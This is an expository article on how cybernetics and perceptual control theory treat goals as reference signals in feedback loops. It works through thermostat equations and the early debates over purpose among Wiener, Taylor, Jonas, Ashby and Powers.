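# Goals as reference signals in cybernetic and perceptual control theories of behaviour

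## What is a reference value, and how does a feedback loop hold a variable to it?

A reference value is the value at which a system holds a quantity by counteracting whatever would push the quantity away from it, such as the 20 degrees set on a thermostat. Several bodies of theory use this idea to explain purposeful behaviour in people and animals. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took its name from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 book. Perceptual control theory goes back to a 1960 paper by William T. Powers and two colleagues. Self-regulation psychology studies how people pursue goals and correct their course. In all of these, a goal is a reference value, and behaviour is what a system does to keep a sensed quantity close to it.

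*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) directly compares a thermostat, which keeps a room at its set temperature whatever the weather and however many people come in, with a person who brings a relationship to marriage despite disapproving parents and competing suitors. How much the thermostat can explain about the person is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly how a thermostat works.

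### Once round the loop

A simple example is a thermostat whose heat output is strictly proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, though most household thermostats are cruder. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near the reference value. A sensor converts the temperature into a signal inside the device, which perceptual control theory calls the perceptual signal. This can be a voltage, and the name does not imply awareness. A second signal, the reference signal, represents the setting, here 20 degrees. A comparator subtracts the perceptual signal from the reference signal. The difference is called the error, a quantity with a size and a sign that does not imply a mistake. The output stage converts the error into heat, the heat warms the room, and the sensor registers the new temperature, which closes the loop.

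Cold air outside, an open window or a crowd of guests would change the room's temperature if the heater did nothing. Outside influences like these are called disturbances. The thermostat has no sensor for them and responds to them only through their effect on the room's temperature.

This is negative feedback because the deviation drives action that reduces it. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on industrial controllers, state that when more output raises the variable, the controller should increase its output if the error is positive and decrease it if the error is negative. Error determines heat, which in turn determines error. Åström and Murray (2006) warn in *Feedback Systems* that this makes ordinary reasoning from cause to effect circular, so one has to analyse the system as a whole. This analysis needs only a little algebra.

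### The loop equations

Powers and colleagues give one equation for each part of the loop. The equations describe the steady state, in which the reference and the disturbance have stopped changing and the system has come into balance.

| Part of the loop | Equation | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | p = KiQi | Room temperature Qi produces the perceptual signal p |
| Comparator | e = r − p | The reference signal r minus p gives the error e |
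| Output | Qo = Koe | The error produces heat output Qo |
| Environment | Qi = KfQo + KdD | Heat and the disturbance D together fix the room temperature |

Each K is a constant that converts one quantity in the loop into the next. Most of the amplification usually happens at Ko, where a faint signal controls a large flow of energy. In an animal, the corresponding step turns weak nerve signals into muscle force, sometimes hundreds of pounds of it.

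To find where the temperature ends up, start with the first equation and substitute the others into it:

p = Ki(KfQo + KdD) = KiKoKf(r − p) + KiKdD

The product KiKoKf is the loop gain, G. It measures how strongly a signal affects itself after one trip round the loop. Writing G for the product and collecting the terms in p gives (1 + G)p = Gr + KiKdD, and therefore

p = [G/(1 + G)]r + KiKdD/(1 + G)

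The perceptual signal is the sum of two parts, one from the reference and one from the disturbance. The loop gain determines how much each contributes.

### The same loop in numbers

Suppose the reference is 20 degrees and, on a winter day, the room would be at −10 degrees without heating. If we choose units so that Ki and Kd are both 1, p is the room temperature, D is −10, and the formula becomes p = 20G/(1 + G) − 10/(1 + G). If each kilowatt raises the room temperature by 9 degrees, a heater that delivers one kilowatt per degree of error has a loop gain of 9, and one that delivers eleven kilowatts per degree has a loop gain of 99.

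| Loop gain | Room temperature | Error | Heat output | Room temperature if the weather turns 10 degrees milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 30 | 0 kW | 0 |
| 9 | 17 | 3 | 3 kW | 18 |
| 99 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 kW | 19.8 |

With a gain of zero the loop is broken, and the room stays at −10 degrees whatever the dial setting. With the dial at 20, a gain of 9 brings the room to 17 degrees, and a gain of 99 brings it within a third of a degree of the setting. The error in each row is 30/(1 + G), where G is the gain and 30 is the difference in degrees between the reference and the temperature of the unheated room.

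The thermostat never quite brings the room to 20 degrees because this heater's output depends only on the error. At exactly 20 degrees the error would be zero, so the heat would stop and the room would begin to cool. An error of 3 degrees keeps the heater running at 3 kilowatts. With a higher gain, a smaller error would produce the same heat.

The last column concerns the disturbance. A change of 10 degrees in the weather changes the unheated room's temperature by 10 degrees, that of the room with a gain of 9 by one degree, and that of the room with a gain of 99 by a tenth of a degree. At the highest gain, the heater's contribution drops from 29.7 degrees to 19.8, which cancels almost all of the 10 degrees of extra warmth. Someone who watched only the heater and an outdoor thermometer would find the two closely linked, although no part of the device measures the outdoor temperature.

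High gain also makes the exact strength of the parts matter less. If the heater in the last row lost half its power, the gain would fall to 49.5 and the room would settle at about 19.4 degrees, 0.3 degrees lower. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this property in telephone amplifiers from 1927. *The Engineering of Purpose* (Cziko, 2000) describes how Black built amplifiers with far more amplification than they needed and gave up most of it through negative feedback. The amplification that remained hardly changed as the vacuum tubes aged, which was a great help on the ocean floor, where the equipment had to run for perhaps twenty years without maintenance.

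Very high gain causes problems because corrections take time, which the steady-state equations leave out. A radiator takes a while to warm a room, so the correction arrives late, and a strong correction that arrives late overshoots. Åström and Hägglund's chapter *PID Control* simulates a proportional controller with gains of 1, 2 and 5. At a gain of 1 the steady error is 50 per cent, which matches the factor 1/(1 + G). As the gain rises, the error shrinks but the response swings more, and with enough gain a loop of this kind will normally become unstable. Another problem with high gain is that the system follows faults in its own sensor as closely as it follows the reference.

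Engineers usually remove the leftover error another way, by adding a term to the output that grows for as long as any error persists. They call this integral action. To see why it works, suppose the system has settled with a constant output and a constant error other than zero. The added term would still be growing, so the output could not be constant. The error must therefore be zero once the system settles. The 3-degree gap in the example comes from purely proportional control, and feedback in general need not leave one.

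Most thermostats do not adjust the heating in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. Early ones switched the heater fully on or fully off, which makes the temperature oscillate around the setting. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches the setting, to allow for the heat still on its way. The proportional version is an idealisation, useful because one can solve it on paper.

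### Acting without looking

In an open-loop system, the result of an action does not feed back to influence the action. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* gives the example of an electric toaster, which heats for a set time regardless of the state of the bread. Its example of closed-loop action is a driver who steers by watching where the car is on the road.

Open-loop action can work well when its assumptions hold. In the winter room, a heater fixed at three and a third kilowatts supplies 30 degrees of warming and brings the temperature to exactly 20, closer than the feedback loop came at either gain. But if the weather turns 10 degrees milder, the fixed heater takes the room to 30. If instead the heater loses half its power, the room drops to 5. The feedback loop with a gain of 99 would have held the room at 19.8 in the first case and 19.4 in the second.

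A mechanism can counteract a disturbance without being a feedback loop. Otto Mayr's *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970) describes a windmill, patented in England by Edmund Lee in 1745, that had pivoting sails attached to a counterweight. When the wind grew too strong for the counterweight, the sails tilted back and checked the mill's speed. Mayr does not count this as feedback control because nothing in the mechanism sensed the speed, which was the variable that mattered. The mill would not have corrected a change in speed from some other cause, such as a lighter load on the millstones. In 1787 another millwright, Thomas Mead, closed the loop by using a whirling pendulum to measure the rotation of the stones and adjust the area of the sails to match.

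### A signal, or the build of the machine

James Watt adapted the whirling pendulum for the steam engine in 1788. In his governor, the engine turns a vertical shaft with a pair of metal balls spinning around it. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and work a valve that cuts the flow of steam; if it slows down, gravity pulls them back in and the valve lets more steam through. The lecture notes *Feedback Control* class this as proportional control and say that it kept the engine's speed only "more or less" constant. That fits the thermostat's gap of 3 degrees. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, but the valve stays further open only if the balls hang lower, which means the engine must turn a little slower.

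The governor has a reference value, the speed to which it returns the engine, but no reference signal. No rod or wire carries the desired speed to a comparator, and no separate part does the subtracting. Gravity pulls against centrifugal force, and the speed at which the engine settles depends on the weights, the lengths of the arms and the linkage to the valve. The float valve in a toilet cistern works the same way. Cziko explains that one changes the water level by moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve. *Feedback Control without Information Processing*, a post on a philosophy blog, uses the float valve to argue that some feedback control involves nothing worth calling information processing. To repair such a device, one has to change its physical parts, such as the angle of the arm, and there is no separate message to correct.

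The equations fit both kinds of device. Mayr himself draws a block diagram of a float regulator from a water clock of the third century BC, with an incoming arrow for the desired position of the float, although the clock contained only a float and a valve. So r is always a number in the engineer's description, and in some systems it is also a physical thing within the machine. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The Parisian inventor Bonnemain fitted his furnace regulator of 1783 with a dial for the desired temperature, and turning such a dial can be described about equally well as moving a part of the mechanism or as sending a signal.

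Because the reference signal is separate, it can vary while the rest of the system stays the same. Engineers often call any reference value a "set point", but the term fits best where the value stays fixed or changes slowly, as on a thermostat. Mayr's example of a reference that changes from moment to moment is the position of the steering wheel in a car with power steering. A thermostat's reference signal comes from whoever turns the dial, whereas organisms, according to perceptual control theory, set their own.

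### Does the thermostat value 20 degrees?

A thermostat regulates temperature, but does it value 20 degrees? To value something, in the sense used here, is to have the attitude that a person or other agent has towards things that matter to it. The dispute is over what that attitude consists of.

Winning (2021), in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, notes that a researcher may call the set point of a feedback system its goal without giving a teleological explanation, one that accounts for an event by the end it serves. The tendency to move towards the set point is a causal disposition like any other. We can explain how the temperature reaches 20 degrees without saying that it *should* be 20 degrees. Likewise, r in the loop equations is a quantity with certain effects, and nothing in the equations implies that 20 degrees is better than 15.

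Philosophers can draw opposite conclusions from this. On the regulation view, valuing something consists in regulating for it, perhaps in a sufficiently complex way. If a thermostat doesn't value warmth as a person does, that is only because its regulation is less complex. On the judgement view, valuing something requires seeing or judging it to be good, worthwhile or desirable, and regulation does not amount to that, however complex it is.

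## How did early cybernetics turn purpose into feedback, and what did its critics reply?

The claim that a feedback machine can have a purpose goes back to a seven-page wartime paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper set out to classify the behaviour of animals and machines in a single scheme, with a definition of purpose that could apply to both. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Bigelow and Wiener had been trying to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

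Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because teleological explanation seemed to require something in the future to cause something in the present. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called belief in such causation "a species of superstition". A torpedo homing in on a ship, however, turns towards it because of signals it is receiving now, without any influence from the future.

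### A tree of behaviours

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Their method, which they call behaviouristic, examines the object's inputs and outputs and ignores how it works inside. They then divide behaviour repeatedly, each time taking one branch to divide further: first active behaviour, then purposeful, then feedback, then predictive.

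| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A soaring bird is passive |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel purposeless |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the activity while it is under way | A machine that follows a moving light uses feedback; a snake striking at a frog does not |
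| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the path of the goal | A cat runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba merely follows a source |
| Order of prediction | How many paths the object has to foresee | One for the cat; two for someone who throws a stone at a moving target |

In this scheme, a goal is "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event, in time or in space. A roulette wheel is designed precisely to favour no outcome. A clock has a use, and its maker had a purpose, but its hands go round in an orderly way without approaching any particular final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose but can equally well fire at random. Reaching the target, however, is part of how a homing torpedo works, so Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

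The paper is slightly inconsistent about the place of feedback in the tree. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog. The strike is over too quickly for a report from the eye to reach the muscles and correct the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the word "feedback" has two senses here. Some signal from the frog has to start the strike, but signals from the goal steer the movement until it ends only in the feedback branch.

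Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that such signals steer. The error controls this behaviour, and they define it as the difference between the object's state at any time and the final state that the observer interprets as the purpose. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, since a torpedo can be as deterministic as a clock. They set questions of causality aside and held that purposefulness, as they defined it, was independent of them. *The Engineering of Purpose* therefore goes further than their paper did when it credits the paper with explaining purpose by present causes that act in a circle. Nahas thinks they most likely believed that causes belonged to the study of an object's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour.

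The paper is less clear about where a goal is located. It defines purpose from outside the behaving object. An observer interprets the behaviour, the final condition involves another object, and the signals come from that object. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues call the purpose of voluntary action a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass of water to the mouth selects the purpose, and the muscles follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex can produce movement but does not, in their phrase, "trip a purpose". This suggests that something inside the person specifies the outcome, as the reference signal does in a thermostat. The paper's classification tree has no place for such a signal, and several later objections are based on its absence.

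### The patient and the glass of water

The paper's one piece of medical evidence came from a question that Wiener put to Rosenblueth, which Nahas recounts. Wiener and Bigelow knew that a feedback machine can overshoot its target, overcorrect, and swing back and forth more and more widely. Wiener asked whether there was an illness in which a person trying to pick up a pencil did the same. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Doctors called it purpose tremor, and it often went with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

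Correction itself can produce this. Suppose the hand is 1 centimetre to the left of its path and the nervous system corrects it in separate steps, each a fixed multiple of the last error. If the multiple is 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.5 centimetres and then to 0.25. If it is 2.5, the first correction leaves the hand 1.5 centimetres to the right, the second leaves it 2.25 centimetres to the left, and the third about 3.4 to the right. Each correction is in the right direction but so large that the error grows. Delay can have the same effect in a loop that corrects continuously. A correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the hand the way it is already going, which is why the paper describes badly damped feedback as turning positive at certain frequencies.

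From this likeness, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. They reported no measurements, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence for such a large claim. The resemblance fits their wider thesis better. If people carry out their purposes by feedback, their movements should sometimes fail in the way feedback loops fail, and this tremor appears when the patient reaches for something and is absent at rest. Even so, a person might use feedback to carry out a purpose without the purpose itself being feedback.

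### Taylor's compass needle

Richard Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, objected to the paper's definitions one after another in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving, because it changes in relation to its surroundings. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper doesn't define. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and almost anything that moves ends up in some relation to something.

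One of Taylor's counterexamples was the magnetic compass. If someone pushes the needle aside, it swings back until it points north, so it has a final condition correlated with the earth's magnetic field. It also seems to fit his paraphrase of negative feedback, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. The further the needle turns from north, up to a right angle, the more strongly the field twists it back.

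Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal that year. They complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself, but conceded, in a passage that von Glasersfeld quotes, that it seemed desirable to regard the compass needle's motion as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. They classed its behaviour as passive. Their original classification had allowed purpose only in active behaviour, so, as Nahas notes, they had to revise it, and under the revised version a weighted roulette wheel's behaviour is also purposeful. It is hard to see how that version would exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. They could still deny that the needle was teleological, since they had reserved that word for active behaviour under feedback control.

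Von Glasersfeld thinks Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded more than they needed to. He argues that the magnetic field alone determines where the needle settles, just as the wind determines the direction of a weather vane. A feedback mechanism instead responds to the relation between an incoming signal and an internal reference value, so the same signal can lead to different actions. This answer is better than theirs, but von Glasersfeld attributes it to the 1943 paper, which mentions only a margin of error with reference to a goal. The answer also cannot require a separate reference signal, because Watt's governor, a standard example of feedback control, has none. The governor still differs from the needle because it controls the much larger power of the steam, whereas the needle has no power supply to control.

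In their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also described a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human drove the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

In his rejoinder, Taylor supplied the missing account by proposing that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future, a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about, and the behaviour itself. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him can be said to have believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent does not need to infer his purpose from observing his own behaviour. In the car example, someone watching from the pavement may be unable to tell whether the driver means to kill the man or to frighten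 him and brake at the last moment, but the driver already knows.

A cybernetician can accept that difference and place it inside the controller. The two drivers have different reference values for the final distance between the car and the man, so they would act differently at the end. On Taylor's broad account, a desire need not be felt and a belief need not be thought, so he must explain why a stored reference value, together with some stored link between actions and their results, could not count as both. But his account does show that describing the car's path leaves something out. It does not go as far as the judgement view, because desiring something does not obviously require judging it to be good.

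Taylor also pointed out in his rejoinder that the cybernetic thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, where the examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Wiener knew Perry from his student days at Harvard and corresponded with him, although Nahas describes the evidence of influence as limited and circumstantial. Perry belonged to a group of philosophers and psychologists who wanted to keep purpose within the study of behaviour, while stricter behaviourists were trying to do without it.

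### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat may crouch at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. This behaviour clearly has a goal, but there is no mouse for the cat to reach a correlation with, and no signals from a mouse to steer it. The 1943 definition therefore seems to imply that the cat is not after a mouse.

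Scheffler also argued that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat that pounces on a mouse ends up in a definite relation to the mouse, and also to the skirting board and the spot on the floor where it lands. The definition gives no way to pick out the mouse as the goal.

An internal reference signal accounts fairly well for a cat that waits at an empty mouse hole. A thermostat with a broken boiler still carries a signal for 20 degrees in a freezing house, and a cat could likewise carry a signal for a caught mouse whether or not there is one to catch. The error stays large, which helps to explain why the cat keeps waiting. The explanation depends on what the signal stands for. The thermostat's reference for 20 degrees is whatever signal its sensor would produce at 20 degrees. By the same reasoning, the cat's reference would be whatever its senses would deliver with a mouse in its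 paws, but a good clockwork mouse might deliver the same thing. The feedback loop does not settle what makes the signal a signal for mice, which is a question about representation.

The signal also rules out many of the surplus goals. A thermostat that keeps a kitchen at 20 degrees also keeps the butter soft, but the butter's softness never enters the comparison, so the heater does not respond if someone swaps in a harder brand. The room's temperature, the sensor's temperature and the sensor's output voltage remain as candidates, because the thermostat normally holds all three steady. But if a lamp warms the sensor by 5 degrees, a thermostat with high loop gain will hold the voltage where it was and let the room fall to about 15. The loop itself keeps the perceptual signal constant. To say that its goal was a warm room, and that the lamp made it miss that goal, one has to assume that the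 sensor is meant to measure the room's temperature, a purpose that came from the people who installed it.

### The pilot who leaves the torpedo

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, had made this dependence on people central to his *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He left the engineering to specialists and disputed the larger claim that the same concepts explain machines, living things and minds. If true, that claim would give philosophy its first unified account of matter and mind since Aristotelianism. Jonas held that cybernetics could not provide such an account because it had no concept of need, concern or interest.

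Jonas began with the idea of a final condition. A torpedo heading for a ship passes through a series of states, and in each of them its parts do what the forces acting on them require. The current in its motor determines how the rudder moves, whether the torpedo is on or off course. In that sense the machine is equally "satisfied" at every step. Someone who wants the ship sunk sees the last state as success and the earlier ones as stages on the way, but Jonas argued that for the torpedo, no state is more of a fulfilment than another.

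But the machine does distinguish between the states, since its rudder turns when there is an error and stays still when there is none. The cells of a starving animal also do what physics requires from moment to moment. If that were enough to rule out purpose in the torpedo, it would rule it out in the animal too, unless living things are exempt from physical law. The argument therefore fails to show that the torpedo is not directed at anything. Jonas has a stronger argument if his point is that an error, which is only a difference between two signals, does not make the torpedo badly off. The cybernetician would need some further reason to say that it did.

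Jonas then imagined a torpedo with a human pilot inside. The purpose of hitting the ship is plainly the pilot's, and the torpedo is his instrument. Jonas held that if a regulator replaces the pilot, linking the sensors to the rudder as he did, the purpose leaves with the pilot. The regulator is one more mechanical part, with no more purpose of its own than the rudder has, and it would be odd if installing it gave the whole torpedo a purpose.

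A cybernetician can answer by dividing up the pilot's job. The pilot keeps the torpedo pointed at the ship because he wants to sink it, perhaps so that his side will win. The regulator takes over only the pointing. Similarly, a helmsman ordered to steer due west is trying to hold that course, though he may not know why the captain chose it. On this view, the torpedo keeps the pilot's narrow purpose but not his wider ones. Jonas could reply that the pilot might see a red cross on the hull and turn away. An engineer could add a device to detect red crosses, but someone would have to decide that it should override the rest. In an artificial controller, the chain of reference values leads back to a person. The thought experiment leaves open whether it could end inside the machine.

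The case of the pilot depends on a distinction between having a purpose and merely serving one, as a hammer does. Rosenblueth and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between the clock's usefulness and the torpedo's behaviour, but they classed the torpedo as purposeful in itself, whereas Jonas classed it with the hammer. Nahas similarly argues that a machine's purpose is always relative to an agent who makes or uses it, so one cannot explain the agent's purposes by treating the agent as a kind of machine.

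This distinction is sound, but it does not divide cases as neatly as Jonas needs. A faulty torpedo may circle round and home in on the submarine that fired it. It then serves nobody's purpose, but it still corrects its course towards a target, which a hammer never does. Being directed at something is therefore different from being useful to someone. The cybernetician can add that an aim from outside can become one's own, since people acquire many of their aims from parents and teachers. Jonas can still reply that a person can come to care about an aim that someone else supplied, and that nothing in the torpedo's circuits corresponds to caring.

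Finally, Jonas tries to explain where caring comes from. A living thing does not depend on any particular portion of matter, but it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist, a condition he called "needful freedom". A machine still exists when it is switched off, but an organism that stops this exchange for good is dead, so something is at stake for it in what it senses and does. Jonas thought that need, felt in animals as hunger or fear, turns an object into a goal, and that sensors and muscles joined in a loop could not do this by themselves. The torpedo is a good example for his argument because hitting the target destroys it.

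The best cybernetic answer is that need can be part of the loop. Hunger can work as an error signal for the body's supply of food, and an engineer could in principle build a machine that must find fuel and replace its own worn parts or fall apart. Failure would then have consequences for the machine too. Jonas would probably have wanted more, because he thought we recognise concern in other living things only through our own experience of being alive. In his view, an observer who knew only physics would see atoms gathering and dispersing, but no organism with a stake in anything. He may be right about how we come to recognise life, but his account offers no way to settle disputed cases such as the amoeba or the self-repairing machine.

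Jonas's condition also differs from the judgement view. An amoeba needs food, and on his account it may have purposes, though it presumably makes no evaluative judgements. Jonas requires the goal to matter to the organism itself, an idea that Mark Bedau and later theorists of an organism's own good developed.

### Putting the goal inside

Cziko observes in *The Things We Do* that early cybernetics left unclear how a system represents a purpose and where the purpose comes from. The word "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only in connection with purpose tremor. Powers complained that Wiener's diagram showed the reference signal as an input from outside the system. Others had meanwhile begun to place the goal inside the system.

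The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned purpose into feedback with the homeostat, a machine he built in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled an electric current to all four units, including its own, so that a movement in one disturbed them all. If the currents balanced, the magnets stayed near the centre. If a magnet passed a set limit, a switch in its unit stepped through 25 randomly chosen connections until the magnet stayed within the limit. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. One feedback process acted on the magnets, and a second changed the connections of the first whenever a magnet passed its limit.

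The magnets' positions stood for what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for an animal to survive. The goal was now to keep some of the system's own variables within a range, which required no outside object. This avoids the problem of the empty mousehole and comes some way towards Jonas's idea of need. In 1952, Nahas reports, Ashby told a cybernetics conference that he would treat the organism as a mechanism whose "fundamental task" was "keeping itself alive", and compared the essential variables to dials on a ship that have to stay within a certain range. Nahas objects that the ship's existence does not depend on its dials. The objection applies with more force to the homeostat, because a magnet that swung too far harmed nothing and the limits were simply those Ashby had chosen.

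George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram brought the internal goal into psychology in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They proposed replacing the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour with a loop they called the test-operate-test-exit unit. A person hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes the nail if the head sticks up, and tests again, stopping once it is flush. Each operation can contain smaller units of the same kind, so striking the nail involves lifting the hammer until it is high enough and then bringing it down. The goal is the condition that ends the loop, and it is already part of the person's test before the first strike.

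Miller and colleagues distinguished this condition from a value. They divided a motive into two independent parts: a value, which belongs to a person's picture of the world, and an intention, which belongs to the plan the person is carrying out. Someone hammering a nail on an employer's orders may run the whole loop correctly, including the last test, without seeing any value in having the nail flush.

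## What does perceptual control theory say a goal is?

*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) treats a goal as a reference signal. The signal specifies what the organism is to sense, but not what it must do to sense it. In the same year, Miller, Galanter and Pribram instead placed the goal in the test that ends a loop.

Powers (1973) summarised the theory in one sentence of *Behavior: The Control of Perception*: "For human beings, behavior is the control of perception." Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, give the example of how people respond to bright light. The iris narrows, or the person looks away, moves into the shade or puts on sunglasses. All four behaviours bring the amount of light reaching the eye back towards the same level, though they would seem unrelated to someone who recorded only the movements.

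Powers's claim is narrower than the common-sense view that people act for the sake of results, because a control system can act only on results that reach its sensors. The 1960 paper concludes that even the systems that deal with human relationships "cannot even know" what is going on outside. They bring their own signals to a reference level, and everything else they cause is a by-product.

### Four blunders

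In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that cybernetics had missed its chance to change psychology because of four blunders.

Powers called one of these mistakes the machine analogy blunder. In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists had remarked that whenever anyone used the word "model", he replaced it with "analogy". Powers answered that engineers had copied people. Before the 1930s, only people could do jobs such as adjusting a process to keep an acidity meter at a chosen reading. To build a machine that could do this, engineers had to work out what the human operator was doing, and they built separate parts to perceive, compare and act. This history proves less than Powers wanted. A machine can do a person's job by other means, as a pocket calculator does, so the success of the machines does not show that the brain contains comparators.

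The objectification blunder is to describe behaviour by the effects that matter to an observer. A heater, for example, controls only its sensor's signal. The manufacturer has made that signal depend on the room's temperature, so the buyer naturally thinks that the heater controls the warmth of the room. An organism's senses were not designed to serve an observer in this way. Powers thought the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had made a great discovery but described it from the wrong point of view when he concluded that consequences control behaviour. From the organism's point of view, Powers wrote, behaviour exists only to control the consequences that affect the organism.

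The input blunder began with a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. An arrow labelled "input" enters a subtractor from the left, and the resulting error drives the rest of the system. An arrow labelled "output" leaves on the right, and a branch from it leads back to the subtractor. The "input" arrow is the reference signal, but a psychologist who sees the word thinks of a stimulus, so the diagram seems to show a stimulus going in and a response coming out, with feedback as a refinement. The senses belong where the feedback path leaves the output, and the diagram omits disturbances altogether. Powers suggested relabelling the output arrow "irrelevant side effects".

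Engineers drew the reference signal as an input because people set the references of artificial controllers from outside. Powers argued that an organism's reference signals are set by processes inside its body, which nobody else can access. "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose," he wrote. Anyone who mistakes this signal for a stimulus therefore locates the organism's purpose in the environment or overlooks it.

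The arrow's label doesn't change the mathematics. In 1960 Powers and colleagues had cited the same diagram without objection, noting only that Wiener's "input" was their reference level. The label matters because it affects what psychologists look for. Redrawing the diagram doesn't show whether organisms generate their own reference signals.

The last blunder Powers describes, the man-machine blunder, concerns a common experiment in which a person moves a control to keep a cursor on a mark. Textbook diagrams called the gap between cursor and mark the "error" and fed it into a box labelled "man". For Powers, the gap is only something the person sees. The person could just as well hold the cursor a fixed distance from the mark, as a helmsman may hold the compass several degrees off the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north. If a participant did this,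 the experimenter would stop the session and explain the task again. Once the participant complies, the analysis defines error by the experimenter's goal, and the data don't show that the participant could have chosen a different one. The same criticism applies to the 1943 paper, which measured error from whatever final state an observer took to be the purpose.

### From honesty down to the tongue

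The theory needs more than one loop to explain how the brain can move a muscle despite its reflexes. A reflex loop in the spinal cord resists changes in the muscle's length and tension. If the brain sent a command straight to the muscle, the command would act as another disturbance and the reflex would oppose it. Powers, Clark and McFarland proposed that the higher system instead changes the reflex's reference signal, so that the reflex itself brings the muscle to the new state. The higher system sends down "not a muscular force, but a goal". The same arrangement can repeat upwards, with each level setting references for the one below and only the lowest level acting on the outside world.

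By 2011 the scheme of Powers and colleagues had eleven levels, each for a different kind of perception. Suppose a woman wants to be an honest person, and a friend asks what she thinks of his novel. Her answer might fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Level | What she perceives and controls |
|---|---|
| System concept | The kind of person she is |
| Principle | How honest she is being |
| Program | Telling him that the ending is weak, and explaining why if he looks hurt |
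| Sequence | The words of the sentence in their order |
| Category | Each sound as an instance of the right word |
| Relationship | Her voice as louder than the café around them |
| Event | One whole spoken word |
| Transition | The tongue moving up |
| Configuration | The tongue resting behind the upper teeth |
| Sensation | The feel of that contact |
| Intensity | The strength of single signals from skin and muscle |

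Her idea of the person she wants to be sets a high reference for honesty. While the friend waits and she says nothing, she perceives herself as less honest than that reference, and the error starts the program of telling him. The program requires a sentence, the sentence requires a series of words, and each word requires movements of the tongue. At the lowest level, muscles tighten until their signals match the reference set by the level above.

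The arrangement is useful when something goes wrong. If the café gets noisier, she raises her voice. If a dentist has numbed her mouth, her tongue has to move differently to make the same word. If the friend still can't hear, she can write the same sentence on a napkin. She might even put off the conversation until he has slept, dropping the whole program for the evening without giving up on honesty.

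So she has several goals at once, and an observer who names any of them can be right. Warming the air in front of her mouth is still not a goal, because none of her control loops senses it, just as the thermostat doesn't sense the softness of the butter.

Everyday purposes are often nested. A man presses a button to ring a doorbell, and rings it so that Aunt Mary will open the door. Powers and colleagues distinguish this chain of what, why and how from their own claim that different kinds of perception form layers in the nervous system. The evidence for the particular layers is thin. The theory's originators needed years to distinguish the first five, and the 2011 paper still calls the list tentative, especially at the top. In *Closed Loop*, a periodical that printed email discussions among control theorists, Powers wrote that he suspected eleven layers were too few. He had already warned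 in 1973 that in suggesting content for the model he had "stepped over the bounds" of his knowledge, and that what mattered was the model's form.

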